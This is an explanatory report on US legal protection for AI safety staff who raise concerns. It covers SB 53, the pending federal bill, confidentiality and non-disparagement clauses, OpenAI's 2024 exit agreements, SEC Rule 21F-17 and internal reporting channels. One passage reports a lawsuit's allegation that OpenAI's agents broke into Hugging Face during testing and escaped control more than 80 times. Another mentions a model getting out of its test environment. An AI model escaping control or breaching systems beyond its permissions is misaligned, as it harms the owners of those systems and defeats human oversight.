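# Legal protection and management support for AI safety staff who raise concerns outside their company

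## Why AI safety staff raise concerns outside their company, and what can happen to them

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing or danger. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the workers with the most to report are safety researchers, policy staff and contracted testers. Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to keep them under human control. Policy staff deal with governments and write the rules on what the company may release. Contracted testers are outsiders hired to make a model misbehave before its public release. No American statute specifically covered these workers until 2025, when California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which protects some of them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced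 in Congress in May 2025, would protect many more, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Workers whom SB 53 doesn't cover depend on older laws, written mostly to address fraud, discrimination or unsafe workplaces.

### What the staff know and regulators do not

Most of what outsiders know about an AI developer comes from the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert review for the state's governor, cites an index of 14 large developers in 2024. They averaged 31% for openness about safeguards and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. SB 53 has since required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, so the first figure may be out of date.

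A November 2026 lawsuit suggests how much more AI companies' staff may know about safety failures than outsiders do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face during testing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, this is more than OpenAI had made public and more than outside researchers had found. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles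 it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has dealt constructively with the state. But if the allegations are right, the Attorney General's office learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents but not what had happened, even though it had the power to demand documents. The people who ran and investigated the tests presumably know much of what happened.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped to build a model know enough to recognise its risks. They compare AI with securities trading, where disclosure rules are old and detailed, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has still paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. This suggests that insiders would still be needed even if AI companies had better reporting duties.

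### Employment at will, and three terms

Most private employment in the United States is "at will", which means that either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or statute provides otherwise. Montana is the only state that departs from this rule, by requiring good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. A manager who dismisses a researcher because he no longer trusts her has therefore apparently done nothing unlawful. To challenge the dismissal, she has to find a rule that forbids the real reason for it, such as a whistleblower statute or the claim that courts in most states allow when a dismissal violates public policy.

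A *protected disclosure* is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, because of who makes it, what it concerns and who receives it. If a safety engineer at a large Californian developer tells the state Attorney General, with reasonable cause, that a model due for release could give expert help to someone building a biological weapon, she has very probably made a protected disclosure under SB 53. Telling a friend at a rival laboratory the same thing would not be a protected disclosure.

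*Retaliation* is dismissal, demotion, a threat or any other harm an employer does to a worker because of a disclosure. For example, a company may be retaliating if it takes an evaluator off every release review in the week after she writes to a regulator, even if her title and pay stay the same.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's stated reason for a dismissal is a *pretext*, meaning a reason that hides the real one. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The company says her departure had nothing to do with her objections. The timing is consistent with either retaliation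 or coincidence, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who argue for stronger protection, concede that almost no one could prove which it was. There is the same disagreement over three safety researchers whose dismissal OpenAI defended in October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) give both accounts.

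*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from other industries, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and dating from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of these people suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers. The lower figures count every unknown case as a no, and the upper figures count it as a yes. Four people received death threats. Whistleblowers often become famous because their employer retaliated, so the rate is probably lower among people who report a problem that is then quietly fixed. The sample also leaves out people whose reports had no effect. These cases are evidence that fear of retaliation is reasonable, but weak evidence of how likely harm is for any one person at an AI company.

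### The possible recipients

The recipient is the person or body the worker tells. The table lists possible recipients in order of their distance from the company, and legal protection usually decreases from top to bottom.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Usual protection in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Mend the fault, delay a release | Good, if the law covers the person and the subject |
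| Board | Overrule the management | Much as for a manager |
| Regulator or attorney general | Investigate, demand documents, sue | Good; statutes name these outsiders most often |
| Legislature | Hold hearings, change the law | Uneven; some federal statutes name members of Congress |
| Outside evaluator | Test a model, examine an incident | Little beyond what the company permits |
| Campaign group | Advise the worker, press for change | Little |
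| Press | Inform the public | Little |

Legal protection weakens as reports go further outside the company, mainly because of trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold point out that too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor without punishment. A government office can examine a secret and keep it confidential, which a newspaper has little reason to do. The federal bill therefore protects reports about dangers only if they go to someone inside the company or to an appropriate government official, not to the media or watchdog groups.

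Some laws are exceptions to the pattern that protection weakens as a report goes further outside the company. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 finance law, protects only people who have reported to the SEC from retaliation, so it does not cover an employee who told only her manager. European Union law protects disclosures to the press under certain conditions.

Outside evaluators are independent organisations, such as the nonprofit METR, that test a developer's models or examine its incidents, sometimes from inside its offices. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in categories such as "model architectures", the internal designs of its models, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An employee who stays within those limits has her employer's permission, but the employer can change the limits. *Third-party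 compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that people with confidentiality agreements may fear a breach of contract when they talk to external reviewers, and advises management to explain what the agreements do and do not forbid. Companies have been less welcoming to campaign groups. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports employees who raise concerns, asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

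Whistleblowers who report more than once tend to turn to people outside the company. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of first reports went to someone outside, compared with over 80% of last reports. Earlier research on whistleblowers, which did not share this sample's bias towards famous cases, found the same pattern. A worker whose first report was legally protected can therefore end up, after months and several rebuffs, reporting to someone whom no statute names as a recipient.

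### Contract, company policy and statute

Protection can come from any of these, and they differ in who can take it away.

A contract can protect a worker, for example by requiring good cause for dismissal, but AI staff contracts are better known for their restrictions. Confidentiality terms are common across the technology industry, as are non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company even when it is based on public facts. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in May 2024, tied such a clause to departing employees' vested equity.

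A company policy is the employer's own promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's safety framework, which offers employees who report concerns about the framework "protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, while xAI said its policy was not public and applied only to its employees. Based on that answer, a contracted tester at xAI would have no promise to rely on and no text to check. Even if a policy is generous, the company interprets it and can usually rewrite it. Whether a court would enforce it depends on the wording and on the state.

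Only a statute binds an employer that later changes its mind about protecting staff who raise concerns. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who writes for the labour-law site OnLabor, notes that SB 53 applies to contracts as well as internal rules, so a developer cannot cancel the protection by having staff sign a broad non-disclosure agreement. The federal bill would also make any waiver of the rights it grants unenforceable. For reports that the statute does not cover, the contract still applies, and Bullock and Arnold observe that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even when the company would probably lose.

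### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, a few weeks after the news of OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, by TIME's count. Seven gave their names and six did not. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and the only person to sign by name while employed at one of the companies was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories asked AI companies to commit themselves to four things:

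1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by holding back vested equity or other earned benefits;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as trade secrets stay safe;
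4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand is the hardest for an employer to meet, since it means tolerating a breach of confidence. The signatories softened it by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. They did not say who decides that a process is inadequate or has failed, and a company could fairly object that the person who wants to publish would decide. In a statement at the time, quoted in Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but it did not address any of the four demands.

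The letter's central complaint was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and misstates the test results in public. They write that a prosecutor might be able to convict the company after a disaster, but that before one it is highly uncertain whether its conduct is a crime. Under the law of mid-2025, an employee who reported the results in confidence to a government agency might have had no remedy if the company dismissed her.

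The usual proposal is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" whether or not anyone has broken a law. Employers may object that this phrase is vague, because competent researchers disagree about which models are dangerous. Sayidali and colleagues answer that it has governed disclosures by federal employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. That is a fair answer, but Bullock and Arnold expect that the standard would not protect reports about highly speculative future harms, and much of what AI safety staff worry about has not happened yet.

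### Three questions to ask of any report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts whistleblower laws by whom they protect, on what topics and through which channels. A statute protects a worker who raises a concern only if it covers that worker, the subject of the concern and the recipient. If it fails to cover any of these, another statute may still apply.

In Bullock and Arnold's example, whether SB 53 protects someone depends on their role. The act applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects their "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee who ran the cyber tests fits that description. A colleague in marketing who saw the results probably does not, and a contractor who found the flaw does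 not, although the federal bill would include contractors.

It is harder to show that SB 53 covers the subject of the employee's report. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident of a listed kind, to death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Tens of millions of dollars is far below that, so she would have to argue that an attack on infrastructure could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The act also protects reports that the developer has violated the act itself, and the false statements about the tests might be such a violation. Gantt gives a clearer example of a subject the act leaves out, chatbots that draw users into emotional dependence and contribute to psychotic episodes. A report about them would probably be protected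 under the federal bill, as a danger to public health, but not under SB 53.

SB 53 covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not protect an employee who sends test results to a journalist instead, however serious the danger.

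## Checking what a confidentiality contract forbids

AI companies commonly ask staff to sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and some ask for further promises when they leave. An employee signs the first agreement before she knows anything worth reporting, but she may know a great deal by the time she receives the exit papers. She can refuse to sign those, although she may lose money or shares if she does. She needs both sets of papers to work out what she may say, because the exit terms often add to the original ones.

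### The clauses and what they can stop

A *confidentiality clause*, the core of a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids an employee from sharing non-public information such as model designs, test results and release plans, usually even after she has left. She may still discuss public facts and give her opinion of them. A former safety researcher can say she thinks her old employer is reckless, but she is probably in breach if she quotes the unpublished test that convinced her. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that a company may draft this clause very broadly just to be safe, even if it doesn't want to silence anyone, and that very few people seriously consider turning down a job over it.

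A non-disparagement clause restricts opinions that a confidentiality clause allows, so the same researcher could no longer call her old employer reckless. If the clause is mutual, the company also promises not to criticise her.

Some agreements forbid signers from revealing that the agreement exists. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a former employee is silent because she has no complaint or because she has promised not to make one.

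A forfeiture clause can make employees lose money for speaking out, because it lets the company take back equity that has already *vested*, meaning that it has become the employee's own. Technology companies pay much of their staff's income in equity, which vests after a set period. An employee who leaves before then loses her unvested equity even without such a clause. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, told Axios, in its *Scoop* (2026), that he had left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

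An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It doesn't limit whom an employee may tell, and it can't stop a government agency from investigating or suing, because the agency never signed it. But it can keep a dispute out of public view, and an arbitrator can act fast. In March 2025 Meta won an emergency order from an arbitrator telling Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop promoting her memoir criticizing the company. She had signed a non-disparagement clause when she left in 2017. A month after the order, she testified about Meta before a Senate subcommittee.

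### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Her follow-up drew on leaked documents. Under one of these, a separation letter, anyone with vested equity was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep that equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes both stories, and another blogger, Hasnain, quotes the letter from Vox.

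In practice people often had less time. In two cases Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer when millions of dollars could be at stake. She wrote that most former employees gave in. When one refused to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat from cancelling his equity to preventing him from selling it. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff depended largely on sales the company arranged, and equity they could never sell would be worth little to them.

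Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. According to TIME, the refusal put about $2 million in equity at risk. He estimated this was about 85% of his family's net worth, and said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but not publish what he had learned there.

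Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he had not known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

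The leaked papers make these accounts harder to accept. Kwon's signature was on the separation letter. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation documents dated April 2023, and Gizmodo reported that his signature was on some of the provisions for taking back equity. The signatures show that the terms had reached the company's most senior people, though they don't prove that either man read the clauses or knew how staff were using them. In an April 2025 court declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief that the court refused to accept, partly because the brief made factual claims instead of helping with the legal questions.

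On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees, in a memo seen by CNBC, that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also said it would not enforce non-disparagement terms, unless they were mutual, or terms against recruiting former colleagues, and would remove non-disparagement from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered "a majority" of past employees, and the exception for mutual terms may explain why it did not say all.

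The memo left the duty of confidentiality in place. It also did not address barring people from share sales, although OpenAI announced the following month that former staff could sell on the same terms as current staff. A former employee who relied on the memo and then criticised OpenAI would have a good argument if the company changed its mind, but she would be safer with a release signed by both sides. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's change of policy did not change the law that had let it propose such terms, so another developer could still propose them.

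The agreements had also bound people whom outsiders relied on to judge OpenAI. After the memo, former staff began saying publicly whether they had signed, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, collected their statements. (A "canary" here is a public statement that a person is under no secret agreement, which they take down if they sign one.) Beth Barnes, the head of research at the evaluator METR, reported that OpenAI had recently released her. Her colleague Chris Painter said he had never signed. There is no sign that the agreement changed METR's findings, but readers of its work could not have known that one of its leaders had promised not to criticise a company whose models it tested.

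### What other developers promise

One of Anthropic's founders acknowledged in July 2024 that the company had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous models, Anthropic promised not to use such terms to discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and that any such clause would allow them to disclose that it exists. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so an employee would be better protected by having the same promises in her own contract.

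It is unclear what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now ask departing staff to sign. The Wynn-Williams dispute shows that Meta will enforce a non-disparagement clause, but she signed hers in 2017 and did not work in AI safety. Former employees' silence doesn't show whether they signed such a clause, since they may have promised not to mention the agreement.

### The complaint to the SEC, and Rule 21F-17

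In July 2024, a letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers asked Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to enforce the rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators, the Associated Press reported. The letter followed a formal complaint. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reports that the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to investigate both the old agreements and OpenAI's efforts to correct them. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit paperwork.

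Senator Chuck Grassley, who had received a copy of the letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements, how often employees had asked permission to speak to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had granted permission, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He set a deadline of 15 August.

No SEC penalty against OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known. According to LexBlog, the SEC's first case under the relevant rule since Paul Atkins became chair in 2025 came only in May 2026, against the shoe retailer Foot Locker. The SEC rarely announces that it has closed an inquiry, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the complaint, settled the matter informally or never pursued it.

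The whistleblowers relied on Rule 21F-17. Paragraph (a), which FindLaw prints in full, prohibits anyone from hindering a person who wants to report a suspected breach of securities law directly to the SEC's staff. That includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The rule makes an exception for certain information from a lawyer's representation of a client, so it gives a company's in-house lawyer less freedom than its engineers.

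The SEC has read the rule broadly. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*, a law firm's account of settlements with seven public companies, notes that the SEC has brought cases without evidence that a clause had deterred anyone. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* describes how the SEC extended the rule to private companies, an extension that matters to staff at private AI developers. The firm, which represents whistleblowers, also says the SEC has found clauses unlawful if they require employees to notify the company after a disclosure.

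The penalties can be small. *SEC Enforcement (2026)* reports that Foot Locker paid $148,000, without admitting the findings, over separation agreements that about 148 departing employees had signed to receive severance pay. That is about $1,000 per agreement, and a penalty at that rate would have little effect on a company the size of OpenAI.

The rule's legal basis is also less certain than the SEC's record suggests. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) points out that every company the SEC has pursued for violating the whistleblower protections has settled, so no court has decided whether the wording of these contracts impedes anyone. Some lawyers argue that the SEC exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person". The National Law Review found one decision, from a federal court in New York, that rejected this argument.

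The main limit for AI safety staff is that the rule protects only communication with SEC staff about securities law. If a company tells investors that its model passed a safety test it failed, an employee can report that to the SEC. But there may be no securities violation to report if the company releases a dangerous model after telling everyone the truth about it.

### The immunity for trade secrets

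A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Much of what safety staff handle would qualify, and a person who discloses it wrongfully can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". This immunity also covers contractors and consultants. A worker who sues her employer for retaliation may also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in court if any filing containing it is under seal.

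Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts they sign with staff. An employer that leaves out this notice cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the worker under the act. The omission doesn't void the contract, and the worker still has the immunity.

The immunity applies only to liability under trade-secret law, so a company might still try to sue for breach of contract, although courts are often reluctant to enforce a contract against a confidential report of lawbreaking. The report must also concern a "violation of law", so an engineer who suspects only that a model is dangerous has no clear immunity, even if she tells only a government official.

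### Labour law and California's limits on secrecy

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to discuss pay and working conditions with each other and with outsiders, including the press. A company therefore can't forbid its testers to complain together about 80-hour weeks before a release. The act excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors, which leaves out many senior safety staff and outside testers. Because the act concerns working conditions, it usually wouldn't cover a complaint that the model might harm the public unless the staff could connect that risk to their working conditions.

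In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, decided that an employer breaks the law merely by offering ordinary employees a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Under that ruling, exit papers like OpenAI's could be unlawful even if the company never enforced them. But the ruling overturned Board decisions from only three years earlier, and a Board with different members could reverse it.

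California law goes further in some respects. The Silenced No More Act, passed in 2021, bars employers from using exit agreements to stop people from discussing workplace conduct that is unlawful or that they have reason to believe is unlawful. Employers must also tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have met this requirement, since seven calendar days usually include five business days, but it was unreasonably short for a decision about millions of dollars. The Act does not override a company's right to protect trade secrets.

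Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent staff from reporting violations of law to a government agency or to managers. It also has an exception for rules that protect trade secrets, so the federal immunity matters even to Californians. Neither Californian provision helps much when a danger breaks no law. SB 53 covers some of these cases and the federal bill would cover more, since both are written to override contracts for the disclosures they protect.

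### One clause and three recipients

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco, who is not a supervisor, has signed a contract with this invented term: "The employee shall not disclose information about the company's models to any outsider, or make any statement that may harm its reputation, without written consent." She learns that a model failed a safety test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that the company told investors it had passed.

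If she reports this to the SEC, the company can't lawfully enforce the clause against her. The consent requirement probably violates Rule 21F-17 even if the company never enforces it. She can include the technical details needed to explain the failure, because the trade-secret immunity covers a confidential report of suspected fraud. But if the company had made no false statement, she would probably lose both protections. She would then have to decide whether the danger was grave enough to report to the state Attorney General under SB 53.

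The immunity also covers what she tells a lawyer when seeking advice about reporting the fraud, and the lawyer has a professional duty to keep it confidential. A court would be unlikely to enforce the clause against her for seeking legal advice. Her position is weaker if she suspects no violation of law or wants advice on publishing the results, because the immunity covers only disclosures made to report or investigate a violation. In that case, she could first describe the problem in general terms and let the lawyer ask for any details he needs.

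Talking to a journalist is her riskiest choice. Rule 21F-17 covers only communication with the SEC, and the trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to the press. She might argue that California law lets her discuss the false statement as an unlawful act in the workplace. The company would reply that the statute covers how employers treat their staff, not what they tell investors. Even if she won that argument, she would have no right to hand over the test results. She would have a stronger case if she and her colleagues told the journalist about the hours they had to work, because those are working conditions.

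### Taking documents

The right to report a fact doesn't necessarily include a right to copy the file that proves it. Employers often require staff to return all company material when they leave, and may be more willing to sue over a download than over a conversation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly does not protect people who access material by unlawful means, so an engineer who borrows a colleague's password to open a restricted folder could be liable even if she sends the contents only to a regulator.

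Courts tend to look at how much a person took and why. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a federal appeals court held that an employee who suspected fraud against the government had breached her confidentiality agreement by copying almost 11 gigabytes of company files. The court saw some merit in a public policy exception for whistleblowers, but declined to apply it to someone who had copied so much with so little attempt to select what was relevant.

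An employee who gives company files to a lawyer can still be sued. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and passed them to his lawyer. He invoked the trade-secret immunity, but a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the suit at the outset because it did not yet have evidence of what he meant to do with the documents. He may have had a good defence, but he would have had to prove it in litigation.

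These cases concerned ordinary business files, and an AI company could argue that its material is more dangerous if leaked. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would let a thief run it without the company's safeguards, and a detailed record of a successful attack on a model could help someone repeat it. An employee rarely needs the weights or such a record to show that her company ignored a failed test. If she can tell a regulator the test's name, its date and who received the result, the regulator may be able to demand the record from the company without her having copied anything.

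## Reporting inside the company first

When a tester at an AI developer notices that a model can get out of its test environment, she will usually tell her manager, who can stop the test until someone fixes the flaw. A formal internal channel is for when the manager disagrees, does nothing or caused the problem. Using it rarely breaches a confidentiality agreement, because the information stays inside the company.

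### What a working channel needs

An employee who fears her manager needs a way to report anonymously. Beri and Baker conclude from their 30 cases that government whistleblower programmes will work better if people can report anonymously, and the same reasoning applies inside a company. Investigators also need a way to write back to her, since a first message rarely contains everything they want to know. In a small team, even an anonymous report may reveal who wrote it, for example if it quotes a test result that only four people saw.

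An employee's report should go to someone outside her chain of command, or it may go to the person who set the release date she is worried about. The company's lawyers are also an awkward choice, because their duty is to the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier OpenAI policy for sending reports through the legal team that would defend the company in a dispute. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asks in its survey whether the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Otherwise, they need permission from the executives they may have to investigate.

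A deadline for responding to concerns matters more at an AI company than at most others, because a model may be released within weeks. Without a deadline, the person who raised the concern can't tell a slow investigation from a refusal, and doesn't know when to take it elsewhere. They also need a way to reach the board, because only the board can overrule the chief executive.

A ban on retaliation has to cover more than dismissal. In an anonymous survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the Berlin support group, one AI employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* also reports a former insider's claim that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. AIWI doesn't say how many people it surveyed, so these answers show that some staff distrust their channels but not how common that distrust is.

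### What SB 53 requires

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required some of these features under section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code (full text on FindLaw). Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

The developer can give notice in either of two ways. It can display a notice permanently in the workplace, give new staff an equivalent notice, and periodically give one to remote staff. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure everyone acknowledges it. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's summary for employers, describes both as required, but the statute requires only one.

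A covered employee of a large developer can report anonymously if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. The company must update her every month on its investigation and its response. To do this without knowing her name, it needs a system that lets her read and answer messages anonymously.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The statute refers to the disclosures and responses themselves, although Greenberg Traurig describes them as summaries. The difference could matter to a reporter because managers who write a summary can leave out embarrassing details. But if she reports just after a quarterly round, the directors may not see her report for almost three months, and the model may be in use by then.

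When a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. Suppose an evaluator reports that the chief technology officer told staff to skip a safety test. The company must still share her report with the chief executive and the board, but it does not have to share it with him. However, the section does not expressly forbid showing him the report, and it does not specify who should investigate him. A careful company would add rules on both points to its own policy.

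An employee needs only good faith to report anonymously through the channel, but the act bans retaliation against her only if she has "reasonable cause" for her belief. Someone who sincerely but carelessly misreads a test result may therefore use the channel, but if the company identifies her, it could argue that the act doesn't protect her.

It isn't clear what a company risks by running a poor channel. The act requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't define the word or set a deadline for finishing an investigation. Greenberg Traurig warns employers of penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, quotes a penalty clause that doesn't mention the internal channel. The clause covers defective safety documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own safety framework.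 Whether a company can be fined for neglecting its channel may therefore depend on whether its framework promised one. An employee can still sue under section 1107.1, and the court may award her legal fees if she wins.

Staff whom SB 53 doesn't cover can sometimes rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which also forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a manager or to a colleague with authority to correct it. The protection applies even if reporting violations is part of the employee's job, which helps safety staff, whose work is largely to find problems. Kodama and Chen point out that a violation of SB 53 counts as a violation of law under this section. So a marketing employee who learns that her company publicly misstated a catastrophic risk is protected if she tells her manager, although she is probably not a covered employee under SB 53.

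### What the companies promise

OpenAI (2026) has published a full policy, which it revised on 12 January 2026. Anthropic has published one that covers only violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) summarises it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), but xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that its policy applied only to employees. Microsoft, which AIWI doesn't rate, makes a brief promise to employees in its safety framework.

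| Company | Who may use it | Subjects | Recipients | Anonymity | Appeal | Outside reporting expressly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Misconduct; AI safety concerns | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or an anonymous line for misconduct; normal business channels, Compliance or the same line for safety | Yes | None stated | Yes, to public authorities |
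| Anthropic | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if that officer is accused | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Meta | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
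| Microsoft | Employees | The safety framework | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Employees only | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

AIWI's summary of the Anthropic policy does not mention appeals or outside reporting. Microsoft's promise is too short to address the remaining points, though its general conduct rules may cover them.

When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. Its procedure for AI safety concerns has none of these deadlines. Compliance promises only to tell the reporter when its review has ended. If the report falls under SB 53, the company still owes the reporter monthly updates.

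The safety review also has a narrower purpose. Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that it was a business or policy decision involving the appropriate people, or escalate it to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation.

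This design is defensible because a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule researchers about risk. But it offers little to an employee who thinks the right executives had all the facts and still made a reckless decision. If she has evidence that someone broke the law or intentionally violated a safety policy, she should say so explicitly, because OpenAI treats either as misconduct and investigates it.

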